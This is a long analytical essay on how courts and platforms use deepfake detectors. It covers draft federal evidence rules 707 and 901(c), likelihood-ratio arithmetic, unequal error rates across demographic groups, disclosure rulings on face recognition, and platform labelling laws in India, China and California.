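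Controlling what lawyers argue does not help jurors recognise a fake. Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier asked 1,783 adults, including judges, lawyers and law students, to classify 28 items as authentic or AI-generated. According to the abstract, reprinted in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026), people did slightly but significantly worse than chance. They performed at chance for images and audio and below it for video and text. They tended to accept fake images and audio as genuine, but to dismiss genuine video and text as fake. Legal training did not help, and people were most confident about the type of material they classified least accurately.

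The finding that people did *worse* than chance may depend on which items were used. If the 28 items were evenly divided, only seven were videos, and a few strange-looking genuine ones could have lowered the result however many people took part. Jurors also hear from witnesses, who can help them when a clip alone does not. It still seems safe to conclude that most people, including judges, can't reliably authenticate a recording by looking at or listening to it.

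Much of detectors' appeal in court comes from how poorly people spot deepfakes on their own. A juror who knows that her own judgment is little better than chance has good reason to defer to a tool that is right nine times in ten, but she is also unlikely to notice when it is wrong.

A general-purpose chatbot is no substitute for a tested detector. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, showed three chatbots videos from OpenAI's Sora generator after removing the visible watermark. Grok failed to identify them as AI-generated 95% of the time, ChatGPT 92.5% and Gemini 78%, according to an article in Capra's memorandum. Newer models may do better. But a litigant who can't pay an expert may well try a chatbot, and its confident answer that a video is real could be worthless.

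### Draft Rule 707: a detector without an expert

A party might try to present a detector's result without an expert. It could call an assistant who uploaded the video to a website and printed the score, or use Rule 902(13), which covers computer output, to file a written certificate in place of a witness. Rule 702 does not clearly apply to either, because nobody is giving an expert opinion.

Draft Rule 707 would close this gap. The version in Furman (2026), *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, would apply to a "product of artificial intelligence" that a party offers without an expert but that would fall under Rule 702 if it came from a witness. A detector's score fits that description. The party would have to give notice and show that the score meets the same four conditions as expert testimony.

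To show this, the party would ordinarily have to provide an expert. In exceptional circumstances, the judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests and objective studies that found a low error rate. The expert would not necessarily have to testify in front of the jury, so jurors might see a score without hearing anyone cross-examined about it. The draft's explanatory note suggests warning jurors that machine-generated evidence can be wrong.

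The note also lists matters for the judge to consider, including whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, whether its training data represent the relevant population, whether others can reproduce the result, and whether independent evaluators and the other party can get access to the system. Under the note, if nobody can explain how a system reached its answer, the judge should in most cases find that the party has not proved the method reliable. This would be a problem for many detectors, because developers usually leave the network to find its own clues. An expert could overcome the problem by explaining how the system was trained and citing validation studies with low error rates.

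An earlier version of Rule 707 drew 59 written comments. Three supported it without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. The Justice Department, whose prosecutors regularly rely on machine-generated evidence, would prefer no rule. In its letter, included in the papers from U.S. Courts, the department argues that doctors already testify about scans without explaining how the scanner works, and that the rule might force parties to hire a second expert for the machine. This concern is fair for established medical equipment but much less so for deepfake detectors, which there is less reason to trust.

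The department also argues that a general test by an outside body is "meaningless" for a forensic laboratory because it does not reproduce the laboratory's own conditions. This is partly right, since detectors perform differently on different footage. But the draft note already covers validation in circumstances similar to the case, and outside tests can still expose a weak product. The letter also raises the concern that one adverse ruling on a tool would encourage challenges to it elsewhere, but this is less troubling if the tool really is unreliable.

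It is unclear how often parties offer AI output without an expert. A witness told the committee, in testimony published by U.S. Courts (2026), that a search in January had found no case in which anyone had tried to offer generative AI's conclusions this way. The American Civil Liberties Union, the New York City Bar Association and Nicole Owens, a federal public defender in Idaho, said that parties were already offering other AI output without an expert. Owens's example, given in May, was software that infers relationships from phone data, not a deepfake detector.

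### Draft Rule 901(c): when a flag shifts the burden

Draft Rule 901(c) concerns the disputed recording itself. It has two steps:

1. A party that says generative AI fabricated an exhibit must present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that it did. Merely calling the exhibit a deepfake is not enough.
2. If the challenger does this, the party offering the exhibit must convince the judge that it is more likely than not authentic.

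(One sentence in Furman's report assigns the second burden to the challenger, but the draft rule and its note are clear.)

In the assault case, the man would first need evidence that the video was fake. If he had some, the woman's testimony would ordinarily no longer be enough, because under the note a witness's knowledge is too weak to settle a serious deepfake claim. She might need an examination of her phone, an expert or both. If the judge admitted the video, the man could still tell the jury that it was fake.

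The draft does not say whether a detector's flag satisfies the first step. Elizabeth Shapiro, who represents the Justice Department on the committee, asked how a challenger could satisfy that step if deepfakes were undetectable. Capra replied that there might be other signs, such as which device a file came from or how it fits among genuine files. A challenger could instead offer a detector's flag, whose value depends on the detector's error rates and on how common fakes are among similar disputed recordings.

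Courts do not reduce the standard to arithmetic, but a rough calculation is useful. A finding of fabrication means that fabrication is more likely than not. If the flag is the only evidence, its precision must therefore exceed 50%. In the notation used earlier, this requires

*p* / (1 − *p*) > *F* / *D*,

where *p* is now the share of fakes among recordings disputed in this way. For a detector that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine recordings, *p* must be above 5.3%. If it wrongly flags 20%, *p* must be above 18.2%.

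Suppose 10% of these recordings are fake. A flag from the first detector would be right two times in three, which could plausibly shift the burden on its own, but a flag from the second would be right only one time in three. A judge who knew only that each tool had returned "fake" could not tell which result was more reliable. Even with the better tool, a third of the flagged recordings would be genuine, and the people offering them would need other evidence to overcome odds of two to one.

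The two drafts may also leave a gap. At the second step of Rule 901(c), the judge decides the facts under Rule 104(a), and the rules of evidence, except those on privilege, do not bind her. Draft Rule 707, according to its title, covers AI evidence "presented at trial". A judge might therefore exclude a genuine video partly because of a detector's score that was too unreliable for the jury. The committee could fix this by stating what a judge must know about a detector before relying on its result at either step.

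Wang, Cerrone and Sevier propose a similar two-step test, but would let a challenger begin with a specific reason to suspect AI. Courts would routinely consider technical screening, the file's origin and history, and expert help, and no single tool would decide the matter. This is sensible, but a weak detector could do harm under this test too if judges accepted every detector's flag as a specific reason to suspect AI.

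### Are new rules needed?

The committee disagrees about Rule 901(c). Its chair, Judge Jesse Furman, argued in May 2026 that deepfakes differ from older forgeries because they are easy to make, hard to detect and especially persuasive when jurors see or hear what a person supposedly did. Other members replied that courts have long dealt with forged signatures, that offering fabricated evidence is already a crime, and that the committee should wait for real cases. The Justice Department feared that the rule would encourage deepfake claims, delay trials and force prosecutors to routinely hire experts.

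The law professor Ed Cheng makes a broader argument against a special rule, in an essay that Capra quotes. Cheng says that if anyone can fake a video, jurors will stop giving videos special trust and judge them by the credibility of whoever presents them. Capra answers that deepfakes may fool many juries before this happens. Even afterwards, he says, jurors would suspect genuine and fake videos alike, while a rule could help courts tell them apart. I think Capra's argument is stronger, at least for the woman in the example, because general distrust of videos hurts anyone whose main evidence is a genuine one.

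The strongest argument for waiting is that judges have seen few disputes over deepfakes. The Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, surveyed all federal district, magistrate and bankruptcy judges. About 45% replied, and 15 of the 931 respondents (1.6%) had encountered a deepfake challenge. Among the rest, 82% said they would require some initial showing before considering such a challenge, as the draft would. A narrow majority of them also wanted the rules amended.

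The survey could count only challenges that somebody raised. One judge described a case in which fabricated recordings had led to the indictment of an innocent person. Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, traces the case to a federal court in Texas, where a confidential informant had given the recordings to the government. Prosecutors dropped the charges without a public explanation, and the fabrication became public only when the informant was sentenced for obstructing justice. Brinsa found no sign that a forensic examination had caught the fabrication. The case is good evidence that a convincing fake can do damage without ever leading to an authentication dispute, but it is weak evidence about deepfakes because nobody has established that AI made the recordings.

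In May the committee decided not to publish either draft for comment and to hear first from technical experts and litigators at its autumn meeting. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, from the interest group Lawyers for Civil Justice, describes that meeting as an October symposium on whether the rules are necessary at all. That month OpenAI and Meta warned that deepfakes could cause difficulties for US courts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026). In early November, however, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project.

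Furman said that Rule 901(c) could not take effect before December 2028 even if the committee published it in summer 2026. The committee did not publish it then, so a revived rule would more realistically take effect in December 2029 at the earliest. Detectors and generators will have changed a lot by then, which is a good reason to write rules about evidence of reliability rather than about any particular technology.

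### State courts and Canada

States can act before the federal committee does. Louisiana's Act 250 of 2025 requires lawyers to use reasonable diligence to verify evidence before they offer it. The National Center for State Courts has published a card of questions for judges who suspect that evidence is computer-generated, covering who has held the file and whether other evidence supports it. Erica Yew, a California judge who has worked with the center, worries that deepfakes could change the burden of proof without anyone deciding to change it, for instance by making a defendant prove that he did not do what a video shows.

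Where AI generation is part of the offence, prosecutors have to prove it beyond reasonable doubt, so a detector's flag strong enough to start an inquiry under draft Rule 901(c) could be far too weak to convict. In September 2026 a New Hampshire jury acquitted the influencer Jaxen Cole in the state's first deepfake prosecution. Sandle (2026), in *New Hampshire deepfake acquittal highlights evidentiary gap*, treats the case as an example of how hard it has become to prove that AI made something. The acquittal does not establish that the material was genuine, or even that the jury doubted AI had made it.

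*Deepfake evidence risks developing faster than Canada’s rules* (Mach, 2026) reports that Canadian litigators also expect more fabricated evidence and more false claims of fabrication. The Canadian Judicial Council has published guidance for judges on both risks. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) notes that the guidance is not binding and creates no new law. It advises judges not to accept a claim that evidence is a deepfake merely because the technology exists, but also not to dismiss the claim without considering it, and to decide based on the other evidence. One of its examples is *R. v. Medow* (2025), in which an Ontario court accepted that deepfakes were improving but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage.

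A detection tool built for courts would not necessarily settle such disputes. Maura Grossman of the University of Waterloo, who proposed an earlier amendment to Rule 901 with the former judge Paul Grimm, has worked on one. Its algorithms gave conflicting results on two real cases. A court could give weight to a result only when the algorithms agree, but it might then miss many fakes. When Ali required all three of his detectors to agree, they caught only 6.5% of the fakes.

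## Whether courts should ask for error rates by group

No federal rule of evidence requires a party to show how well a deepfake detector works on people of a particular sex, age or skin tone. But the ordinary rules on reliability supply an argument for requiring it:

1. A detector's verdict is good evidence only if the detector is reliable on the recording in dispute.
2. When nobody can explain how a detector reached its verdict, the main evidence of its reliability is how often it is wrong.
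3. Detectors can be wrong more often about some groups of people than about others.
4. A court therefore needs the error rates for people like the person in the recording, not an average over everybody.

Courts already ask whether an AI tool was reliable as an expert used it. In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York dispute over a trust, an expert had checked his damages calculation with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot but could not recall what he had typed. The court found no evidence that Copilot was reliable in general or as applied in that case, according to an article in the papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026).

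The claim about error rates is easier to dispute, because under *Daubert* they are only one of several factors a judge can consider. In its letter on draft Rule 707, the Justice Department stresses that the test is meant to be flexible. A judge can examine a human expert's reasoning instead of error rates, but most detectors have no reasoning to examine, so error rates matter more for them than for most experts.

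It is well established that the error rates of research detectors can differ by group. There is hardly any public evidence for commercial products, so a judge cannot assume either that a particular tool has a large gap or that it has none.

The explanatory note to draft Rule 707 comes close to the argument's conclusion. Under the note, a judge should consider whether a system's training data are representative enough to give accurate results "for the population involved in the case at hand" (quoted in Furman's report). Bexis (2025) quotes nearly the same sentence from an earlier version, so the wording has changed little in a year of redrafting. Bexis objects that biased data and similar problems arise whether or not an expert presents the evidence, and argues that the rule should therefore cover both situations.

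In an abstract included in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin argues that existing rules require experts to show that their AI tools are reliable, and that the gap in the rules concerns witnesses who are not experts. If he is right, a judge can already ask an expert for a detector's error rates by group, whatever happens to Rule 707.

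The note's phrase "population involved in the case" does not fit detectors well, however. It could mean the parties, but a detector analyses whoever is in the recording. If a woman's film shows only her attacker, the relevant false positive rate is the one for his group.

Knowing what data a detector was trained on is also a poor substitute for knowing its error rates. Wu and colleagues trained four detectors on the same balanced videos, but the gaps between groups still varied widely from one detector to another. A judge who knew only that the training data were balanced could not have told the best detector from the worst.

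### How a group's error rate can change the finding

The strength of a detector's flag as evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the detection rate divided by the false positive rate. It measures how many times more likely the detector is to flag a recording if it is fake than if it is genuine. To update the odds that a recording is fake, multiply them by this ratio:

odds after the flag = odds before the flag × (*D* / *F*).

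Suppose a detector catches 90% of fakes in both group A and group B, but wrongly flags 2% of genuine recordings of people in group A and 8% in group B. The vendor tested it on five times as many recordings of group A as of group B and advertises the average false positive rate, 3%. Before anyone runs the detector, the other evidence suggests a 5% chance that the disputed video is fake, or odds of 1 to 19.

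| False positive rate used | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the flagged video is fake |
|---|---|---|
| Group A: 2% | 45 | 70% |
| Advertised average: 3% | 30 | 61% |
| Group B: 8% | 11.25 | 37% |

Civil courts usually decide whether something is more likely than not. The flag makes fabrication more likely than not if the video shows someone from group A, but a flagged video of someone from group B is still probably genuine. A court that relied on the advertised average would get the group B case wrong.

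With these rates, the finding depends on the group only if the chance of fabrication before considering the flag is between about 2% and 8%. The flag is not enough for either group below that range and is enough for both above it. Nobody can estimate such chances precisely, and the calculation assumes that the flag and the other evidence are independent. Even so, it shows that a difference of a few percentage points in false positive rates can decide an issue.

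The gap in false positives hardly affects the value of a "genuine" verdict, but a gap in detection rates does. Suppose the false positive rate is 2% in both groups, while the detector catches 90% of fakes of people in group A and 70% of those in group B. If a video had a 50% chance of being fake before the test, a verdict of "genuine" would lower that chance to 9% for group A but only to 23% for group B. Courts therefore need both error rates for each group, measured at the threshold the examiner used.

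### When a flag starts an inquiry

Draft Rule 901(c) sets a stricter standard for proving a recording authentic. If judges applied it whenever any detector flagged a recording, unequal false positive rates would create unequal legal burdens. Among 1,000 genuine recordings from each group in the example, the people offering 20 recordings of group A and 80 of group B would face the stricter standard. Some would fail to meet it because they had lost the device or couldn't pay for an expert.

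The disparity could grow if challengers try several detectors and present only the result that helps them. The draft requires notice of the evidence of fabrication, but not of tests that found none. If five detectors had these false positive rates and made mistakes independently, 10% of group A's genuine recordings and 34% of group B's would be flagged by at least one of them. Real detectors probably share many mistakes, which would lower both figures, but the result would still depend partly on which detector the challenger chose.

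A judge who knew the detector's error rate for group B could see that a flag alone did not make fabrication more likely than not, at least if the chance of fabrication was 5% before the flag. This would protect people with genuine recordings, but a correct flag would then carry less weight for someone in group B who really does appear in a deepfake, and only a better detector can help both.

### Which group?

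People belong to many groups at once. The man in the assault video might be 60, dark-skinned and bearded, and the video might have been filmed at night on a cheap phone and compressed by a messaging app. Each of these facts could change the false positive rate, and no test collection will contain many recordings that match on all of them. This is the reference-class problem, in which a single case belongs to many classes with different rates and statistics alone cannot show which rate to use.

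The overall error rate has the same problem, because it also depends on a reference class, which is whatever people and recordings the vendor happened to collect. A court that uses the overall rate instead of a group's rate is still choosing a class, and probably a worse one.

A sensible approach is to use the narrowest group for which there are enough test recordings and some evidence that the trait affects errors. A hundred recordings per group may be too few. If a detector flags 2 of 100 genuine recordings from one group and 8 of 100 from another, the 95% confidence intervals for the true rates overlap, at about 0.2% to 7% and 3.5% to 15%. With 1,000 recordings per group and the same rates, the intervals narrow to about 1.2% to 3.1% and 6.4% to 9.9% and no longer overlap. The recordings should also show different people. For now, this would limit most courts to broad categories of sex,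 age and skin tone.

Recording conditions may matter more than any of these, as LADDER's many false positives on unfamiliar footage suggest. A court that asks about skin tone but not about the footage's source or compression could miss the larger problem.

An examiner can sometimes avoid choosing a group by testing the detector on other genuine videos of the same person, preferably from the same phone and in similar light. This would also address the draft note's concern with validation in circumstances similar to the case. If the detector flagged none of 50 such videos, its false positive rate for that person under those conditions would probably be below 6%. But this estimate assumes that the videos are independent tests, which they are not if they were all made on one afternoon. Testing on genuine videos also can't measure how well the detector catches fakes of that person. In the assault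 case, the man has no reason to cooperate, so the examiner would have to find genuine videos that already exist.

### Bringing race into the courtroom

A court can use error rates by skin tone only if somebody decides which rate applies to the person shown. Many judges will dislike that, and they may dislike the result more, because a detector's flag could shift the burden of proof when a video shows a light-skinned man but not when it shows a dark-skinned man. This would look like unequal treatment, whether or not constitutional equality rules allowed it.

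But giving both flags the same weight would also be unequal, because it would put more genuine recordings of dark-skinned people under suspicion. An error rate measures how well the detector works, so using rates by group casts no doubt on anyone's honesty. A court that used the share of fakes among recordings of a group, by contrast, would be doubting one person's video because of what other people did to members of that group. A judge can ask for false positive and detection rates by group and still base the initial chance of fabrication only on the evidence in the case.

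Courts can also use group rates without assigning anyone to a group. An expert could report the rates for all groups side by side, as American DNA laboratories have long done with match probabilities. Or the judge could apply the worst well-measured rate to everyone. In the example that rate is 8%, so a flag would mean a 37% chance of fabrication whoever was in the video. This disadvantages people in group A who are challenging a real deepfake, because the flag is stronger evidence for them than the judge would allow. The disadvantage is small if the detector works well for every group. If it is large, the party offering the detector has a good reason to find a better one.

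### Weight, admissibility and what jurors have instead

Since a 2023 amendment put the standard of proof into the text of Rule 702, federal judges have had to settle whether a detector's evidence is reliable before the jury hears it. A lawyer defending a detector might accept that its error rates differ between groups but argue that this affects only the weight of the evidence, which is for the jury. According to Furman's report, many courts and litigants used to treat the rule's reliability requirements as questions of weight, and this was one reason for the amendment.

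Judges need not exclude every detector whose error rates differ between groups. Even for group B, the flag in the example is fairly strong evidence, because it multiplies the odds of fabrication by more than 11. It is stronger evidence for group A, but that difference affects how much weight to give the flag rather than whether to admit it. Admissibility is in doubt when nobody can provide an error rate for any group or conditions reasonably close to those in the case, because the judge then has little basis for finding the method reliable.

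If the gap affects the weight of the evidence, jurors have to know about it. The draft note suggests a general warning about machine-generated evidence, which would be the same for a detector with a 2% false positive rate as for one with 8%. Jurors need the numbers, preferably as counts, such as "of every 100 genuine recordings of people like this man, the detector wrongly flags about eight."

If a court excludes a detector, jurors may rely more on how the video looks, and people asked to spot AI-generated material do about as well as they would by guessing. A detector that is less accurate for one group than another can still be much more accurate than guessing. So excluding it only in cases about group B could leave that group's members worse off, since they could not use it to support a genuine recording or expose a fake one.

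Jurors also have other evidence, such as testimony and records from the phone, and a detector's flag can distract them from it if they overrate the flag. A juror who applied group A's error rate to someone in group B would put the chance of fabrication at 70% instead of 37%. Telling jurors the error rate for the right group is therefore usually better than excluding the detector.

Courts should exclude some detectors. If one caught 90% of fakes but wrongly flagged half of the genuine recordings of people like the man in the video, its likelihood ratio would be only 1.8. A flag would raise the chance of fabrication from 5% to about 9%, which is too little to justify the risk that jurors will treat the flag as conclusive.

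### Getting the figures

All this assumes that the parties can find out the error rates. The closest precedents concern face recognition, which compares faces rather than looking for signs of a fake. The leading early case is *State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* (2023), decided by the New Jersey Appellate Division.

In November 2019 a man robbed a shop in West New York, New Jersey. A state intelligence centre ran a still from surveillance footage through face recognition and found no match. A New York police detective then took another still from the footage and named Francisco Arteaga as a "possible match". Two shop employees separately picked his photograph from sets of six.

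Arteaga's lawyers asked for 13 items about the search. These included the software's name and source code, its false match and false non-match rates, and whether those rates came from tests or real use. They also wanted the edited images and the full list of candidates. Prosecutors supplied two items. A defence expert said the training data and the "class-specific performance" for the images in the case were critical to judging the result, which amounts to asking for error rates by group.

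The trial judge refused to order the rest, partly because prosecutors planned to rely on the two witnesses rather than on the software. The appeals court reversed this in June 2023, holding that Arteaga needed the information to defend himself properly. The court reasoned that if the software had picked the wrong man, the witnesses would have been choosing from photographs that did not include the robber. It made the prosecution responsible for obtaining the information because the technology was new and untested in New Jersey courts. It also cited research suggesting that software trained on too narrow a range of faces often does badly with non-white faces.

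The same logic would apply if police used a deepfake detector to decide which recordings to trust and then built a case without mentioning it. But a defendant can win the right to information too late for it to help much. According to Route Fifty's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency to cops' use* (2024), a judge had ordered Arteaga held in jail until his trial, and the reversal came more than a year after the trial judge's refusal.

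New Jersey's Supreme Court narrowed the ruling in June 2026. In *State v. Tybear Miles*, Fasciale (2026) wrote for a unanimous court that judges should not treat the 13 items as a checklist. Police investigating a murder had run a man's Instagram photograph through face recognition. One search ranked Miles eighth out of ten candidates, while in another the top five results were all pictures of him. The court ordered prosecutors to disclose what the software was, how they had used it, and key measures of its performance, including "publicly available documentation related to error rates". Miles could get source code or other trade secrets only if he showed a particular need. In its story on the decision, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States after face recognition errors.

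Public documents will not help a defendant if the vendor has never published error rates by group. If it has measured them but treats them as confidential, he may need an expert to explain why they matter to his case. The court pointed to the expert's declaration in *Arteaga* as the kind of support that Miles had not provided. A defendant could therefore have a right to the figures in principle but be unable to afford the expert he needs to get them.

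These decisions also have limited reach. New Jersey gives criminal defendants unusually broad access to the prosecution's files, and other states need not follow it. The decisions also do not help a woman who reports an assault if the police drop her case because a detector flagged her video. She is not a defendant, and her case may never reach a trial where anyone could question the detector.

Prosecutors and defenders disagree about disclosure in their comments on Rule 707. In its letter to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, the Justice Department warns that a party may be unable to produce training data that belong to another company or cover much of the internet. It fears that opponents would use the rule to demand access to proprietary tools, raising costs for the companies that make them. It adds that very few litigants can afford to hire an expert as a precaution. The federal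 defender Nicole Owens argues that courts should examine proprietary systems more closely because their training data and validation are often hidden, and their results look neutral to jurors even when nobody knows the error rate.

The American Civil Liberties Union, which supported action on Rule 707, had also backed Arteaga's appeal. It argued that prosecutors had to obtain the information from the New York police because the police had run the search for them. This matters for detectors too, because a prosecutor will often rely on a result that another agency obtained from a private vendor.

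Error rates by group would answer much of the Justice Department's objection. Measuring them requires only access to the detector and a large set of recordings whose origin and subjects are known, not training data or source code. The department accepts that a party that cannot produce a tool's training data may have other ways to validate it. Such tests would also fit the draft note's discussion of access for independent evaluators.

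Collecting enough recordings is expensive, but a vendor or public laboratory would need to repeat the main test only when the detector was updated or new generators appeared. If each litigant had to commission a test, the requirement would favour the wealthier party. A woman who had run her genuine video through a cheap online detector probably could not pay for a test, and she might then be unable to rely on a correct result in her favour.

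Where no such test exists, the judge could at least decline to let a detector's flag shift the burden to her if the flag is the only evidence of fabrication from the man in her video and he cannot provide error rates for people like himself. She could still call witnesses or have her phone examined, and he could look for better evidence that the video is fake.

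## Platform moderation and the laws that rely on detectors

A social media platform may run a detector on everything people upload, whereas a court examines one disputed recording at a time. On a platform, an error rate that sounds low can therefore affect thousands of people a day. Laws in India and China push large platforms towards this kind of scanning, but neither country's laws set a minimum accuracy for the detector.

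### From upload to appeal

When someone uploads a video, the platform's software can score it before anybody watches it. If the score is above a threshold, the platform may label the video, stop recommending it, or remove it. Removing a genuine video usually does more harm than labelling it, so a careful platform would set a higher threshold for removal. After acting on a video, the platform may notify the uploader and give them a chance to appeal. If they appeal, an employee or another program checks the video again.

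Platforms also use copy matching. After a platform decides to remove a picture, software computes a digital fingerprint of it and blocks uploads with the same fingerprint. Unlike a detector, this software doesn't assess whether a face is real, so skin tone should not affect its accuracy. But if a detector's mistake led to the first removal, copy matching will repeat that mistake on every copy.

Suppose people upload a million videos in a day, 1% of them deepfakes, and a detector catches 9,000 of the 10,000 fakes. The number of genuine videos it flags depends on its false positive rate:

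| False positive rate | Genuine videos flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 990 | 90% |
| 1% | 9,900 | 48% |
| 3% | 29,700 | 23% |

Even at 1%, which many vendors would be happy to advertise, most of the flagged videos are genuine.

Suppose half of the genuine videos and half of the fakes show people in group A, and the rest show people in group B. If the false positive rate is 1% for group A and 3% for group B, the detector flags 4,950 genuine videos of group A and 14,850 of group B every day. A platform that measured only its overall false positive rate, 2%, would not notice this difference.

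### What five laws require

| Law | Main duties start | Who must detect what | Accuracy required | Duty concerning unequal errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India's amended IT Rules | 20 February 2026 | Large platforms must check whether uploads are synthetic | No figure | A review for bias, but in the rule on copy matching |
| China's labelling measures | 1 September 2025 | Platforms must check metadata and label any traces of AI they detect | No figure | None specific to groups |
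| California's AI Transparency Act | 2 August 2026 | Makers of popular AI generators must offer a tool that recognises their own output | No figure | None |
| EU Digital Services Act | 17 February 2024 | Nobody has to run a deepfake detector | No minimum, but platforms must publish indicators of accuracy | Very large platforms must assess risks of discrimination |
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | 19 May 2026 for platforms | Platforms must look for identical copies of intimate images that victims report | No figure | None |

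### India: checking before publication

India's rules cover realistic audio, images and video made or altered by computer. Platforms with more than 5 million registered users must ask uploaders whether their material is synthetic, use technical measures to check the answer, and label what proves to be synthetic, according to a summary by the law firm JSA, *Amendments to the 2021 intermediary rules* (2026). *IT Act & Rules*, a set of answers from India's IT ministry (MeitY), adds that platforms must make this check before publication and suggests using metadata or "detection signals".

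A platform can't use metadata to catch someone who strips it from a deepfake and answers "no". A platform that takes the duty seriously will therefore probably have to run a detector on nearly everything, much as in the invented example. Some people who truthfully answer "no" will then get a label on their video that implies they lied.

Detectors are also trained to answer a different question from the legal one. According to JSA, the rules exclude good-faith edits such as colour correction, noise reduction and compression, provided they don't distort the content. Many phones make some of these edits automatically, which could raise a detector's score. One detector, UnivFD, can flag many genuine smartphone photographs.

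A detector's mistake can lead to more than a wrong label. Platforms must not allow synthetic material that misrepresents what a real person said or did in a way likely to deceive. A user who breaks the rules may lose her account, and the platform may disclose her identity to a victim who complains. Suppose a woman posts a genuine video of an assault and her attacker complains that it is a deepfake. If a detector wrongly flags the video as fake, the platform could remove it and, in the worst case, give him her name.

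India's removal deadlines leave platforms little time to catch detectors' mistakes. Platforms have three hours to obey a removal order from a court or an authorised official, down from 36. For complaints about nudity, sexual material, morphed images or impersonation, MeitY gives a deadline of two hours, down from 24. These deadlines start with an order or a complaint, so they don't themselves require anyone to search for deepfakes. However, IANS's *India Tightens Deepfake Rules* (2026) names two government detection tools, Saakshya and AI Vishleshak. If an official based an order on a false positive from one of them, the platform would have three hours to notice and object.

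The rules also make it safer to remove too much than too little. A platform that removes material in compliance with them keeps its "safe harbour", the legal protection from liability for what users post. One that knowingly fails to act against unlawful synthetic material can lose it. Suppose that leaving a fake online costs the platform *M*, wrongly flagging a genuine video costs it *W*, and *q* is the chance that a particular video is fake. Flagging is cheaper on average when

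*qM* > (1 − *q*)*W*, or *q* > *W* / (*M* + *W*).

If a missed fake costs ten times as much as a wrongful flag, the platform saves money by flagging any video with more than a 9% chance of being fake. Annoyed users cost the platform something, so *W* isn't zero, but the calculation is the same no matter whose genuine videos the platform flags.

### Meta's copy matching in India

Under these rules, large platforms must now use automated tools to find and block posts "exactly identical" to ones they have already removed on official orders. Meta restricted 5.44 million items in India in the first half of 2026, up from 41,357 in the previous six months, according to the Reuters article *What is Modi’s automated takedown law* (Vengattil and Kalra, 2026). *Meta Streamlines State Censorship in India with Automated Takedowns* (Iyer, 2026) describes Meta as acting without a separate government order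 for each item.

The youth wing of India's opposition Congress party has sued Meta and the government. The youth wing says Meta's system blocked birthday greetings, a wedding invitation and other harmless posts that had only the name or photograph of the party's leader, Rahul Gandhi, in common. The legal news site LiveLaw has brought its own challenge after losing videos about Supreme Court proceedings (Sinha, 2026, *India’s Opposition Party Takes Meta’s Automated Takedowns to Court*). Meta says the system looks for "100% identical copies". Both sides could be partly right if a banned post and a harmless one contained the same photograph. The Delhi High Court has adjourned the Congress case until 18 January.

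These 5.44 million restrictions are not evidence about deepfake detectors. But copy matching is much simpler than deciding whether a face is real, so it is worrying that a large company may already be getting it wrong at this scale.

The rule on copy matching also contains the closest thing to a fairness duty in Indian platform law. Vengattil and Kalra report that it requires "appropriate human oversight" and periodic review of the tools for accuracy and bias. A separate rule requires platforms to check whether uploads are synthetic, so the review probably does not have to cover deepfake detectors. Even if it does, a platform could review a tool for bias without measuring false positive rates by sex or skin tone.

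India's government has proposed further changes in a draft dated 30 March, according to the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Statement on India's Draft IT Amendment Rules 2026*. The draft would require labels on synthetic videos to stay visible throughout. The Indian digital rights group SFLC.in objects in its *Comments on the Draft IT Second Amendment Rules, 2026* that people can remove watermarks. A constantly visible label would also make false positives more damaging, because everyone who watched a wrongly labelled genuine video would see the label.

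### China: three degrees of certainty

China's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025, English translation reproduced by AGORA) require platforms to word their labels according to the evidence. If a file's metadata identifies it as AI-generated, the platform must label it as AI-generated. If only the uploader says so, the platform must label it as possibly AI-generated. If neither applies but the platform detects traces of AI, it must label the material as "suspected" AI content.

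Labeling content as suspected AI is better than a plain "AI-generated" label, because viewers can see that the platform isn't sure. But the label doesn't show how often such suspicions are wrong, or for whom. The platform must also write information about the content into the file's metadata, so a genuine video can still carry a mistaken label when it is shared on other sites.

China requires platforms to label the traces of AI generation they find, but not to search thoroughly for them. Yu Yonghe, an official at the Cyberspace Administration of China, writes that the system does not make detection mandatory, because platforms differ in what they can recognise (February 2026 article, translated in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*). Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, still uses technical tools to find and label suspected AI material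 that its creators have not declared, according to Caixin Global's *China enforces AI content labeling rules to curb misuse* (2025).

By Yu's preliminary count, Douyin and other large platforms had labelled more than 220 million items within four months. He doesn't separate labels based on metadata or declarations from those based on detection, so we can't infer anything about false positives from the total. He also says the labels are becoming useful for identifying forgeries when courts gather evidence. If a platform wrongly labels a genuine video, the label could then be used in a trial as evidence that the video is fake.

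The measures do prohibit harming other people's lawful rights through improper labelling. Someone whose video was wrongly labelled could perhaps rely on this, but her complaint would concern only that label. To show that the platform mislabels her group's videos more often, she would need figures that the measures don't require anyone to collect.

### California and the TAKE IT DOWN Act

California's law requires any company whose image, video or audio generator has more than a million monthly users to put a hidden marker in its output and offer the public a free tool that finds the marker. The tool checks provenance and need not judge whether a face looks real, so it isn't a deepfake detector in the sense used here. The law doesn't specify an error rate, but there is little reason to expect the tool to err more often for one skin tone than another.

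However, each tool only has to recognise its own company's output, and people can remove the markers. A video without a marker could be genuine or come from another generator. From January 2027, large platforms in California will also have to look for standard provenance data and show users what they find. They must not knowingly strip out such data, as X did from the AI-generated images that Ali checked. If this works, platforms will need to guess from appearances less often, and fewer people will depend on how well a detector handles faces like theirs.

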